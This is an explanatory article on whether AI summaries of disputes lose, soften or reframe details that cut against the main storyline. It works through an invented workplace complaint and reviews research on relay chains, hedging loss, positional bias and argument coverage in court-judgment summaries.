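# Whether AI summaries of disputes keep the details that cut against the main story

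## What a disconfirming detail is and how a summary can lose it

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise meeting transcripts, chat histories, case files and complaints. Summarising a dispute carries a particular risk because the people involved disagree about what happened, and the reader may have to decide between them. A manager who reads one paragraph instead of sixty messages sees only the facts that the model kept.

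Most records of a dispute favor one account of who did what to whom. This account, the *dominant storyline*, is the one supported by most of the source or by its most prominent voice. A *supporting detail* is a fact or statement in the source that makes this account more likely, and a *disconfirming detail* is one that makes it less likely or makes the blame less clear. The dominant storyline may well be true, but a reader who never sees the disconfirming details can't judge how well supported it is.

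### An invented complaint

The following dispute is invented. Dana complains to her manager that her colleague Lee bullied her in a work chat. The chat runs to 60 messages, and a third colleague, Sam, also writes in it. The manager asks a language model for a short summary and receives this:

> Dana has complained about Lee's conduct in the team chat. Lee called her slides "embarrassing" in front of colleagues, wrote "you're finished" to her, kept messaging after she asked for a break, and took her name off a client call. Dana also wrote that Lee talked over her in Monday's meeting. There was tension on both sides, and Lee apologised that evening.

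Ten details in the chat bear on the complaint. Six support Dana (C1 to C6) and four cut against her account (D1 to D4).

| Detail | What the chat contains | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Lee calls Dana's slides "embarrassing" in front of the team | Kept |
| C2 | Lee writes to Dana: "you're finished" | Kept |
| C3 | Dana writes that Lee talked over her in Monday's meeting | Kept |
| C4 | Lee sends four more messages after Dana asks for a break | Kept |
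| C5 | Lee takes Dana's name off the invitation to a client call | Kept |
| C6 | Lee leaves two of Dana's direct questions unanswered | Dropped |
| D1 | Lee apologises that evening | Kept |
| D2 | Dana mocks Lee first, with a joke about Lee's last presentation | Turned into "tension on both sides" |
| D3 | Sam, who sat in the meeting, remembers it differently: Dana and Lee both interrupted | Dropped |
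| D4 | "You're finished" answers Dana's question whether her draft needs more work | Dropped |

*Omission* means that a detail in the source does not appear in the summary. The summary omitted D3 and D4, but it also omitted C6, so omission alone is no sign of slant. The loss of D4 does the most damage because it changes the meaning of something the model kept. Dana's question shows that "you're finished" is an answer about a draft, and without it the words look like a threat.

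*Softening* means keeping a detail in a weaker or vaguer form, so that it barely challenges the main story. D2 is a specific act by a particular person at a particular time, before Lee did anything. "Tension on both sides" leaves out the act, who did it and when, so a manager could read it and still suppose that Lee started the quarrel and Dana only answered back.

*Reframing* means keeping a detail but presenting it so that it fits the storyline it originally cut against. The summary above doesn't do this, but it would if its last clause read "by that evening even Lee was apologising for what had happened." In the chat, the apology counts somewhat in Lee's favour because it shows a colleague regretting a bad afternoon. The new wording keeps the apology but makes it read as a confession.

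Which of these labels fits a detail depends on the main story. If Lee had filed the complaint, Dana's joke would be a supporting detail and "you're finished" would be a disconfirming one. Legal psychologists make the same observation about evidence in general. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (2026) describes a fact's weight as depending partly on how it fits an explanation that is still taking shape.

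### Why a check for false statements passes the summary

Every sentence in the summary of Dana's complaint is true, but much of the work on the reliability of AI summaries looks for statements that the source does not support. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) gives a typical checklist for factual consistency. An evaluator checks each summary sentence for facts or opinions from outside the source, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations between people and things, and outright contradictions of the source.

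The summary passes all four checks. It contains nothing from outside the chat, the names are right, and Lee did write "you're finished" to Dana. A careful evaluator could perhaps mark the quotation as a distorted relation because it misleads. But the quoted words match the source exactly, and the evaluator would have to read the message before them in the chat to see the problem. The summary omits Sam's recollection, so there is no sentence about it to check.

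*LOOMSUM* (2026), which presents a method for summarising long financial reports that mix text and tables, calls the same failure "grounded omission". The source fully supports the summary, but the summary lacks the claims that a reference summary emphasises. In one of the paper's case studies, the summary's statements were accurate, but it omitted four claims about foreign exchange that the reference summary treated as central. Finding the gap required a reference summary to compare against, which Dana's manager does not have.

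### How a model writes a summary, and what has to go

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the instruction, the source text and the words written so far, and the software picks one of the likely candidates. Unless the instruction asks for it, there is no separate step for listing the source's details and deciding which to keep, so the content is chosen as the words are chosen. This may favour a storyline. After "Lee called her slides 'embarrassing' in front of colleagues, wrote 'you're finished' to her", another thing that Lee did to Dana is an easier continuation than Sam's memory of Monday's meeting.

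The summary has 63 words for 60 messages, so it has to leave some details out. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in financial analysis, cites earlier work in which what models treated as important matched human judgment only weakly.

The worry is therefore that a summary loses a larger share of one side's details, not that it loses details at all. In the example, five of the six details for Dana came through, but only one of the four for Lee did so at full strength. If the model had dropped details from both sides at the same rate, the manager would know less about the quarrel but would have no added reason to lean towards Dana.

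Such a pattern can have mundane causes. Disconfirming details are by definition the minority in a source that leans the other way, so each may get fewer words and less repetition. They are often hedged, as a bystander's memory tends to be. Some, like D4, make sense only when a reader connects two messages. Any of these features could make a detail easier to lose, whichever side it helped. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found that hedges and quotations were among the first things to disappear even when models relayed a news story about library renovations to one another. To show that a model drops a detail *because* it cuts against the main story, a researcher would have to hold the detail fixed and change only the side it helps.

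### Why coherence might tilt the loss

Research on how people retell stories, which goes back about a century, gives a reason to suspect more than mundane causes. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported the best-known experiments in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In his method, called serial reproduction, one person read a text and wrote it out from memory, a second person did the same with that version, and so on down a chain. Bartlett liked to use folk tales from unfamiliar cultures, above all the Native American story "The War of the Ghosts", because he expected them to change in the retelling. He concluded that what people take for reproduction is "really a construction, serving to justify whatever impression may have been left". On this view, people form an overall impression first and then report the details that support it.

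Textbooks often overstate this. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall note that Bartlett also recorded accurate recall, including a woman who could still produce two proper names from "The War of the Ghosts" some ten years later. He conceded that the experimental conditions favoured abbreviation. They also describe a prediction of his theory that the textbooks overlook. People absorb new material into a *schema*, an organised body of past experience. Material that does not match the schema but can still be absorbed gets transformed, while material that resists absorption should persist more or less unchanged. If that holds for workplace quarrels, an ambiguous line such as "you're finished" is more likely to be changed than a plain apology, because it needs so little change to fit.

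Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists who studied rumour in the 1940s, split the process of rumour into three parts. *How the Health Rumor Misleads People's Perception in a Public Health Emergency* explains these parts and applies them to a wave of panic buying in China during the COVID-19 outbreak. In *levelling*, a story grows shorter and easier to tell. In *sharpening*, people select a few details from a larger context to report. In *assimilation*, the listener's own habits, interests and feelings influence what they take in.

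Levelling happens in every summary and favours neither side. Sharpening explains why a quotable line like "you're finished" survives when the dull question before it does not. A slant would come from assimilation. *The rumour spectrum*, a later study, followed four rumours through social media data and could confirm only assimilation. The paper's possible explanation is that levelling and sharpening may happen too early in a rumour's life to show up in its data.

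Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors weigh evidence for and against a defendant. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) describes their *story model*, in which jurors summarise the trial as a story, with motives and causes, and decide from that story rather than adding up the evidence item by item. In one of their experiments, 130 students heard the same hundred statements from a murder trial, half from the prosecution and half from the defence. When the prosecution's statements came in the order of the events and the defence's in the order of the witnesses, 78% voted guilty. When the orders were swapped, 31% did. Each side did much better when its story was easier to assemble.

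After giving a verdict, mock jurors were also more likely to "recognise" sentences from the story that matched their verdict, whether or not those sentences had been part of the trial.

Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe what makes a juror accept a story. Acceptance depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the story accounts for the evidence, and *coherence*, which requires the story to be consistent, plausible, and complete. The juror's confidence also depends on *uniqueness*, the absence of a second coherent story. Coverage protects a defendant in principle, because a juror who has sat through the trial may notice that a story ignores much of what the witnesses said.

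Dana's manager does not have that protection. Without D3 and D4, the story of a bully covers everything in the summary she reads, contains no contradiction, and has no competing explanation. It meets every condition for a confident judgment, partly because the model removed the evidence that would have made it fail.

Softening the detail to "tension on both sides" may be hardly better than omitting it, because it gives Lee about as weak a defence story as he or she could have. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports that mock jurors convicted 48 to 54% of the time after hearing a weak defence story and 42 to 45% of the time after hearing none. The weak story did not help the defence, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

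### One experiment on passing a case along

The story model describes people who have to reach a verdict, but an AI model writing a summary has no verdict to reach. Work on *coherence-based reasoning* bears on this gap. The theory, which Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak developed in the late 1990s, treats the elements of a problem as a network. Elements that fit together strengthen each other and elements that conflict weaken each other, until most of those that remain strong support the same conclusion. Evidence shapes the conclusion, and the emerging conclusion changes how strong each piece of evidence seems. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, write that the process can strengthen, weaken or "morph" an element to bring it into line. Trial lawyers know the effect from practice, and Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* warns that once listeners adopt a story, facts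 that do not fit it are "rejected, or minimized, or explained away". These roughly correspond to omission, softening and reframing, in that order.

In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) asked whether this happens to people who are not trying to decide anything. They used a made-up libel suit in which an investor, Smith, had posted a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an internet bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued Smith. Each side had six arguments, which formed six points of dispute, including whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and whether Smith acted out of spite.

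In the third of their experiments, 166 students first rated the substance of these points as separate questions, before they knew there was a case. They then read the case under one of three instructions. Some expected to decide it as a judge, and others expected to receive more information later. The last group heard nothing about judging and expected to pass the arguments on to another student. The researchers told them to convey the major ideas and not to worry about exact wording, which is close to asking for a summary. All the students then rated the arguments again before the researchers asked them for a verdict.

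The ratings ran from −5 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more agreement with Quest. Before reading the case, the students who would later side with Quest and those who would later side with Smith differed by 0.32 on average, a gap that chance could explain. The gap was 2.03 after they read the case but before anyone had asked for a verdict, and 2.50 after the verdict. These figures pool three groups, but the pattern was statistically the same in each, so students who were only preparing to pass the case along had moved toward one side or the other about as much as those preparing to judge it. Students' views on separate points had also begun to move together. Those who thought the message was unfounded also tended to think it was spiteful and to liken the internet to a newspaper, which libel law covers.

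Bartlett's participants wrote from memory, but a language model usually has the whole source available while it writes, so forgetting in Bartlett's sense is a poor explanation for what it leaves out. The procedure used by Simon and colleagues is closer to a model's situation, because their students could look back at the case while they rated it, and the shift still occurred.

The experiment doesn't fully answer the question about summaries, for two reasons. The students never wrote their messages to the other student, so the researchers measured how strong each argument seemed, not which arguments the messages would have left out. The case was also deliberately balanced, and 58% of the students ended up siding with Quest and 42% with Smith. This shows people settling on one story. It is reasonable to guess that they would settle on the dominant story when the source favors one side, as Dana's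 chat does, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers limit their conclusions to complex, ambiguous and conflicting cases.

*Diverging Decisions* (2025), a review of jury procedures, reports that mock jurors interpreted new evidence to fit what they already believed, even after a warning not to. It also reports that people are more likely to do this when the evidence is ambiguous.

### From people to models

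Language models may also trim evidence to fit a story. This hypothesis is somewhat plausible because models learn from text that people wrote, including many summaries and news stories, and could pick up the habit if human writers have it. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, argues that ordinary AI summarisation fails because it mimics the human search for one coherent truth. This is an interpretation of the results, and the study did not test whether the mimicry causes the failure. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) likewise notes that models summarising conflicting scientific evidence may drift towards a consensus that does not exist.

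There is also evidence that models' internal activations reflect whether a story is coherent. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) gave models coherent and incoherent versions of short stories; its title is an example of the incoherent kind. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart from the models' activations. It succeeded about 80% of the time when it read the activations at the end of the sentence that did or did not fit. By the end of the story, its accuracy had usually dropped sharply, especially for smaller models. The experiment did not test whether models use this information to leave the odd sentence out of a summary. One could also argue that a model able to detect a misfit is in a good position to report it.

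A direct test would take disputes between people, mark the supporting and disconfirming details in each, and count which ones the summaries keep. No such benchmark appears to exist in the published research. The closest work is *DRAssist* (2025), which tested a system for assisting with formal disputes on 104 insurance cases and 351 domain name disputes. *DRAssist* used Mistral, Llama and GPT-4o-mini to turn each case into a structured summary and found, on reading the results, that any one model might miss important information. It does not report which side the missing information would have helped. It also could not score the summaries in the standard way, because nobody had written reference summaries for these disputes.

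To remedy this, they had a model merge the three summaries into one that agreed with the majority. This guards against one model's mistake, but it could do harm when a disconfirming detail is easily lost. If two of the three models left out Sam's recollection of the meeting, the merged summary would probably leave it out too.

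## What survives when models condense and relay a text

Researchers now run Bartlett's chains with language models in place of readers, each passing a text on to the next. In 2023 Acerbi and Stubbersfield reported that models in such chains show content biases like those of people. Perez and colleagues later tracked how toxicity, sentiment and length change as a model repeatedly rewrites a text.

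In February 2026, Ghafouri and Ferrara published five relay studies with Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of Google's faster models. The model received a text and wrote a message for "the next AI agent", which did the same, and this continued for 100 relays. Each relay was a fresh call to the model, with no memory of the earlier ones, and the researchers always told it to share the important parts. Finally, they asked for a version for a human reader. They repeated each chain 100 times because a model's output varies from run to run.

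### The library story

The first study used an invented news story of 195 words. In it, the city of Riverside will spend $4.7 million to renovate three libraries. The council has approved the plan by 6 votes to 3, the library director is delighted, and a survey finds 62% of residents in favour, 27% opposed and 11% undecided. Councilman Robert Tran, who voted against the plan, calls the timeline unrealistic, thinks the budget will probably grow, and points to a parks project in 2019 that overran by 40%. The main story is that a popular project is going ahead, and most of the details that cut against it come from Tran.

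The researchers marked 26 elements in the story and counted how many remained after each relay. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived all 100 relays. Most disappeared in the first 20 relays, after which the count settled at about nine. By then the story had shrunk to roughly 50 words. The final version, written for a human reader, restored almost nothing because the model no longer had the original.

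| Kind of detail | Example | Survival after 100 relays |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% |
| Money and quantities | $4.7 million; 12,000 square feet | Half or more |
| People's names | Robert Tran | 25–50% |
| Dates | September 2026 | 35% |
| Vote count | 6-3 | 30% |
| Percentages, durations, quotations, claims and hedges | 27% opposed; "cost overruns"; the budget is "likely to increase" | Under 25% |

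Claims and hedges disappeared fastest. Half the chains had lost them after the first relay, the part of the experiment closest to an ordinary summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara also list attributions, which identify who said something, among the losses, but they did not count them as a separate type.

Both sides of a dispute rely on these fragile kinds of detail. In the library story, the director's remark about "a turning point" belongs to the same category as Tran's remark about cost overruns. The survival rates for each type therefore don't show that the model favoured one side.

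The paper prints one of the relayed versions, a three-sentence text that the researchers later gave to human readers. It no longer mentions Tran, the 27% who oppose the project, or the mayor's worry about competing priorities. Tran's objection remains as a statement that the project "faces significant risks", with a high probability of delays and possible overruns of up to 40%.

This is a kind of reframing, but it doesn't make the objection fit the main story. If anything, it makes the objection stronger, because Tran offered the 40% as a warning from an old parks project and the relayed version turns it into a forecast for the libraries. The relayed version also omits that the objection came from an opponent, so a reader would take the risks for an agreed assessment. The supporting side lost details too, including the director's enthusiasm and the 35 new jobs. This version therefore gives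 no sign that the objector's side lost more, though it is only one of 100.

Leaving out who made a claim can do more harm in a summary of a quarrel than in a summary of a news story. If Sam's memory that Dana and Lee both interrupted became "there were interruptions in the meeting", the summary would still mention the interruptions but would omit that the account came from Sam, the only witness.

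### Several viewpoints and competing arguments

Something similar happened when the source consisted of opinions. In the third study, the text set out three views on how much personal data organisations should be able to use. One stressed the benefits, one the risks, and one the trust of the people whose data is used. The text presented these as views that people hold and noted that every option involves trade-offs. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged the trade-offs.

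The first of these figures may exaggerate the loss. A view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords survived, so a thorough rewording could count as a deletion. The relayed version printed in the paper still mentions benefits, risks and trust, but it presents them as three things to balance and no longer attributes opinions to anyone. A second language model, used as a grader, found little increase in advocacy. The relaying model had mostly turned a disagreement between people into a list of considerations, without taking a side.

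The fourth study gives a better idea of which arguments drop out. It used two texts, one about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes and one about hosting a controversial speaker at a university. Each text contained one strong and one weak argument on each side. A strong argument here means one that comes readily to mind and seems relevant. The researchers based the classification on earlier survey research and checked it with another language model. In the housing text, the strong argument for building was affordability and the weak one was lower carbon emissions.

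After 100 relays, the strong arguments kept 25% of their key phrases on average, and the weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against kept about the same share, at 19% and 20%.

Some weak arguments survived much better when relayed alone than alongside others. The environmental argument kept 34% of its key phrases alone, but 14% when it shared the text with the other three arguments. The argument about the university's reputation fell from 38% to 15%, while free speech, a strong argument, rose from 18% to 27%. The paper concludes that competition "selectively destroys" weak arguments. That holds for some of them, but the evidence for a general rule is weaker. Across all eight arguments, competition reduced the share of key phrases kept by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, and with so few arguments, chance could explain the difference (p = .13).

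A reason that counts as weak here can still be correct. A new building's effect on emissions is a legitimate reason to favour it, but not the first most people would think of. Many details that cut against the main story of a dispute are similar. In Dana's chat, "you're finished" answered a question about a draft, which is decisive once somebody points it out but unlikely to be the first thing a reader notices.

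The fifth study, on emotion, includes an actual grievance, written by someone who has left a company after five years and is furious at having been "stabbed" in the back and forced out. After 100 relays, a grading model still classed 94% of the versions as angry. After an instruction to write for a human reader, that share dropped to 59%, and 37% were classed as hopeful. The grader had to choose between anger, anxiety, joy, hope and disgust, so it may have classed some emotionally flat texts as hopeful. Even so, this softening weakens the complaint itself. A summary that softened Dana's messages in the same way would weaken the main story, which is the opposite of what the coherence explanation predicts.

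### What readers notice

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and gave them either an original or a relayed version. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, while readers of the relayed version answered 42% correctly. Of those who read the relayed version, 88% knew how many residents supported the project, but only 1% could identify the councillor who had called the timeline unrealistic. The two groups supported the project to a similar degree.

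Relayed texts also seemed more credible, but this finding comes from different material, two short passages on artificial sweeteners. On a seven-point scale, trust in the heavily hedged passage rose from 3.56 to 4.30 after relaying, and trust in the very assertive one rose from 3.19 to 4.36. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because the researchers had written the originals to be extreme, and almost any plainer version would have sounded more trustworthy. One original called its conclusion "an irrefutable fact".

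Readers did notice some of the losses. They felt less well equipped to form an opinion from the relayed library story than from the original. Their ratings of how fairly the campus speaker text presented both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7, as expected given that the relayed version was two sentences about a "four-pillar framework". That summary was visibly thin, but it is harder to notice what is missing from the summary of Dana's complaint because it is full of specific details.

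How much a chain loses also depends on the instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, reran another relay experiment without the original instruction's words "as accurately as possible", and the messages drifted from the source faster. Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction, by contrast, invited the model to leave things out, and it was applied 100 times in a row. Their chains are therefore a good guide to which details disappear first, but a poor guide to how many a single summary would lose.

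### Tone and position in single summaries

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested single summaries from five families of models and found that 26.42% changed the tone of the source, while 10.12% leaned too heavily on its opening. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The sources were 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a change of label counted as altered framing. To measure reliance on the opening, the researchers cut each source into thirds and computed how close in meaning the summary was to each third. A summary leaned on the opening if it was clearly closer to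 the first third than to the middle one.

Few of the changes in framing reversed the source's tone. In the earlier version's breakdown for four models, summaries that turned a positive source negative, or a negative one positive, each made up at most 2.2% of the total. The most common change was from positive to neutral in the reviews and from negative to neutral in the interviews. Both look more like the flattening in "tension on both sides" than like a summary becoming harsher toward someone. A flatter tone could hurt either party to a dispute, depending on whose case relies on strong feeling or plain blame.

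When a summary does change the tone sharply, it sways readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the reviews. The researchers had picked examples in which the framing changed drastically, so the average summary would presumably have a smaller effect. The models were also weak by late 2026 standards. They included GPT-3.5-turbo and several small open models, the largest being Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. None of the 18 remedies the team tried worked in every case.

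Deciding whether to buy a headset is very different from judging a colleague. In Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, Abeer Alessa, the study's first author, warns that summaries of health documents or school applicants' profiles could also change how readers see a person or a case, but the experiment did not test this.

The position of material in a source can also affect how faithfully models summarise it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several Llama and Mixtral models summarise six collections of long inputs, including scientific articles and groups of news stories. An automatic checker looked for the part of the source that best supported each summary sentence. In four of the collections, the summaries tended to be more faithful to the first and last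 parts of the source than to the middle.

To test whether the middle of an article is simply harder to summarise, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same documents in different orders, with the most important ones at the beginning, middle or end. Depending on the collection, this changed the share of supported sentences by 0.9 to 11.1 points from the original order. Putting the important documents in the middle gave the worst result in two collections and the best in two others. In the longest collection, with 100 documents per summary, putting them at the end worked best.

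These scores measure errors in what the summary contains. Leaving out a document does not lower them, because the method deliberately removes the effect of coverage. On omission, Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which summaries concentrated on the first and last sections of the source. Of the remedies they tried, telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle helped in some collections, but summarising each document separately and then merging the results made the summaries less faithful.

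### From "may" to "is"

The relay chains lost hedges almost at once, but they also shortened the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to certainty when a model only has to reword a text. In one of their examples, a radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as one possible cause of an enlarged space behind the breastbone. The paraphrase by Qwen3, a small open model, states that the disease is the cause.

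Their measure is *certainty distortion*, the share of rewrites that express more or less certainty than the source. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compares the unlabeled source and rewrite and picks the one that states the main finding with greater certainty. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, and opposite verdicts count as a tie. The researchers compared the model's judgments with those of 129 people on 240 pairs. The model agreed with the consensus better than the average person did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), but the people agreed only weakly with one another, so this was an undemanding standard.

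The team tested five models on 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Distortion ranged from 12.5%, when GPT-5.4 nano simplified radiology sentences for patients, to 75.3%, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote scientific findings as news. Even plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings. Most models raised certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it, with exceptions such as Llama 3.3, which more often lowered it in the radiology sentences. Bigger models were not reliably better. In the news task, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its nano version.

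The result was milder for whole documents. In rewrites and summaries of 500 academic abstracts, 15 to 25% of the claims that the researchers could match to the source had changed in certainty, and certainty increased 3 to 11 times as often as it decreased. The researchers treat this as initial evidence because they have not yet checked the document-level judge against human judgments.

This is compatible with the second of Ghafouri and Ferrara's studies, in which timid passages became firmer but confident ones became milder. They relayed ten passages about sweeteners, ranging from timid to absurdly confident, and all ten ended near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. Belem and colleagues also found that very certain scientific sentences became less certain in 20 to 50% of cases for most models, while very uncertain ones became more certain in 50 to 75%. Both studies found movement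 towards the middle, though in Belem and colleagues' study uncertain sentences moved more often than certain ones. Repeated paraphrasing can raise certainty further. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences, it had raised the certainty of 20% after one round and 40% after five.

Average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites when the researchers told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, so the bias nearly disappeared on average. But about four in ten rewrites still conveyed the wrong degree of certainty, which matters to someone whose case depends on one sentence.

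Firmer wording can help either the accuser or the accused. Lee benefits if Sam writes "I think they both interrupted" and the model drops "I think", but is worse off if Dana writes that Lee was perhaps trying to humiliate her and the model drops "perhaps". A source that mostly supports Dana probably contains more tentative accusations than tentative defences, so a model that firmed up every hedge at the same rate would strengthen more accusations than defences. This is an inference, as neither team tested hedges on opposing sides of a dispute.

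### Coherence and its rivals

Besides coherence, more mundane factors could explain why a model leaves out a detail like Sam's recollection: where it appears in the source, how many words it needs, how often it is mentioned and how much it stands out.

Position in the source is the rival explanation with the clearest evidence. Wan and colleagues changed only the order of the documents, and the quality of the summaries changed, so differences in content aren't needed to explain the result. Alessa and colleagues found that some summaries rely on the opening, but this is weaker evidence because they did not reorder the text. Many reviewers put their main point first, so a good summary would resemble the opening even without a position effect. Neither study measured how often a particular detail was lost depending on where it appeared.

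Shortening a text could remove more of one side's details if they take more words to convey. The two words "you're finished" are enough to convey the accusation, but Lee's defence also requires the question. Belem and colleagues compared source and rewrite at matched lengths, however, and found that differences in length did not fully account for changes in certainty.

Repetition is much harder to separate from coherence. None of these experiments varied how often a point appeared in the source. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite 2007 research on political arguments, in which hearing a strong argument once could outweigh hearing a weak one several times, but that research tested people, not models. In a real dispute, the details of the dominant storyline tend to recur, so a model that kept whatever appeared most often would produce much the same summary as one that kept whatever fit a coherent story.

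The study of competing arguments is most informative about salience, meaning how readily a point stands out. Each side had one strong and one weak argument, so the effect of strength could be separated from the effect of side, and only strength made a consistent difference. Valid points can evidently disappear without any preference for one side. The results don't rule out an effect of coherence, though, because the texts gave both sides equal room and had no dominant storyline for an argument to contradict.

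Belem and colleagues tested a different version of the coherence idea, that models change a text to fit their prior beliefs. They asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, compared the answers with the changes in certainty, and found no meaningful relation. This is evidence against an effect of prior beliefs, but it doesn't show whether models change details to fit the rest of the source. That second effect is the one that would matter for Sam, since no model has prior beliefs about Sam.

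A small comparison in the library story comes closer. The 62% in favour and the 27% opposed appear in the same sentence, in the same form and at almost the same length. The printed version keeps the 62% and drops the 27%, so position and length are poor explanations. The model may have dropped the 27% for coherence, since it conflicts with the picture of a popular project, but it also dropped the 11% who were undecided, though that figure doesn't. It may have kept the 62% only because it was the largest number.

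One way to find out would be a role-swap test, which would keep the survey sentence unchanged but rewrite the rest of the article to describe a project in trouble, so that the sentence supports the main story. If summaries then kept the 27% figure more often, the likely reason would be that it fits the story.

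## Court judgments and claim files

To run a role-swap test, a researcher has to know which side each detail helps. Unlike an ordinary work chat, a court judgment provides some of this information, because it names the parties, the question between them, the ruling and the reasons. Legal annotators have also labelled whole collections of judgments sentence by sentence, so researchers can count what a summary keeps.

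A judgment is less like a raw dispute than it seems, because one side has usually won by the time the judge writes it, and much of the text explains why. The main story is therefore mostly the winner's, and the details that cut against it are the points the judge conceded to the loser.

### Counting arguments in Canadian judgments

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) introduces a measure of how many important arguments a summary keeps, and applies it to 1,049 Canadian judgments averaging 4,382 words. Annotators had marked three kinds of argumentative sentence: the *issue* (the legal question), the *reasons* (the court's justifications) and the *conclusion* (the ruling). These sentences make up under 8% of the judgments but two thirds of the expert-written summaries, so a model has to find a few important sentences in a long text.

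The score takes four steps:

1. Collect the arguments that belong in the summary, using the expert's summary as the guide.
2. Have GPT-4o split each argument into *atomic facts*, the smallest statements it contains, and discard any that the argument does not imply.
3. Give a language model the new summary and one fact at a time, and have it mark the fact as covered, missing or wrong.
4. Divide the covered facts by all the facts in each argument, then average over the arguments.

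In the third step, the judging model looks for a named fact, which is easier than noticing without help that something is missing. Elaraby and Litman illustrate the calculation with a search-warrant case summarised by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Role | Argument | Facts covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | A warrant allowed a search of a house for weapons from an attempted armed robbery | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
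| Reason | The justice of the peace had to be satisfied on reasonable grounds | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Conclusion | There was substantial compliance, and the warrant stands | All | 1.00 |
| Whole summary | | | 0.56 |

Llama's summary also includes the losing side's best point, that the warrant relied on hearsay from a confidential source. This does not raise its score, because the point is not among the arguments counted. A low score therefore shows that a summary lacks what an expert would include, but does not show that it favours one side. A concession to the loser would not count as missing if the expert also left it out.

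The measure's scores correlated moderately (0.59) with two legal experts' ratings of 87 summaries, more strongly than those of any of the nine other automatic measures tested.

The researchers then asked eight small open models to summarise each judgment in as many words as the expert had used. The prompt did not indicate what was important.

| Summary by | Coverage score | Facts missing | Facts wrong |
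|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.98 | | |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.72 | 28.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.73 | 27.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.71 | 29.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.68 | 33.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.64 | 36.5% | 4.2% |
| Mistral, 8B | 0.61 | 40.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.55 | 45.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.54 | 46.9% | 4.9% |

Missing facts outnumbered wrong ones by between eight and eleven to one, so a reviewer who checked only for false statements would have caught about a tenth of the problems. The models did better on 40 scientific articles, probably because arguments fill most of a scientific article and are harder to miss. The best model scored 0.80 on these, against 0.84 for the human summaries.

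### Rulings survive better than reasons

The models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. Length or position might explain this, since conclusions tend to come near the end of a judgment and issues near the start. Elaraby and Litman therefore repeated the comparison among arguments of similar length, and again among cases whose arguments came almost entirely at the beginning or the end. The models still covered conclusions best in both comparisons.

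A reader of such a summary is more likely to learn who won than why. This could hurt the losing party, because a judge who thinks the loser was right about something will usually say so in the reasons. But the reasons also contain most of the support for the winner, and the labels don't record which side a reason helps, so the result doesn't show whether the omitted reasons mostly favored the loser.

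The position of the important arguments had a smaller effect. The models drew mainly on the beginning and end of each judgment, and coverage fell somewhat when the important arguments came later. Across the full collection, the correlation between position and coverage ranged from −0.14 to −0.21, so position accounted for at most about 5% of the differences between cases. Still, this result concerns omissions, which the earlier experiments on reordered documents did not measure.

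When the researchers prompted four of the models for the key arguments, only two did better at summarizing the judgments, and both gains were modest.

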